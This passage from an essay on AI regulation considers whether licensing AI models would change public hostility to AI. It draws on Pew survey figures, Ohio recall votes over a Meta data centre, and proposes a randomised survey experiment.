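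None of these surveys shows whether a licence itself would make people more or less hostile to AI. Pew happened to conduct its June interviews while Anthropic's Fable was off the market, and 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. A difference that small could be chance, and it makes a large, immediate rise in alarm unlikely. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, and many respondents may never have heard of Fable.

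The votes in Ohio better show what can happen to officials who give permission. In November 2025 city commissioners in Piqua approved a data centre for Meta. A year later voters recalled three of them, including the mayor, with at least 70 percent voting for removal in each case. Residents of several Ohio towns had complained that officials were not open about such projects. An AI regulator's staff would not face recall elections, but the president and the members of Congress who set up the agency would still face voters after an unpopular approval.

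A better test would be an inexpensive survey experiment. A pollster could tell one random group that a model had passed a government licensing test, tell another that the government had suspended a model, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three how dangerous they thought AI was. The results would show only people's first reactions, but they could separate the effect of licensing on opinion from the effect of electricity bills.
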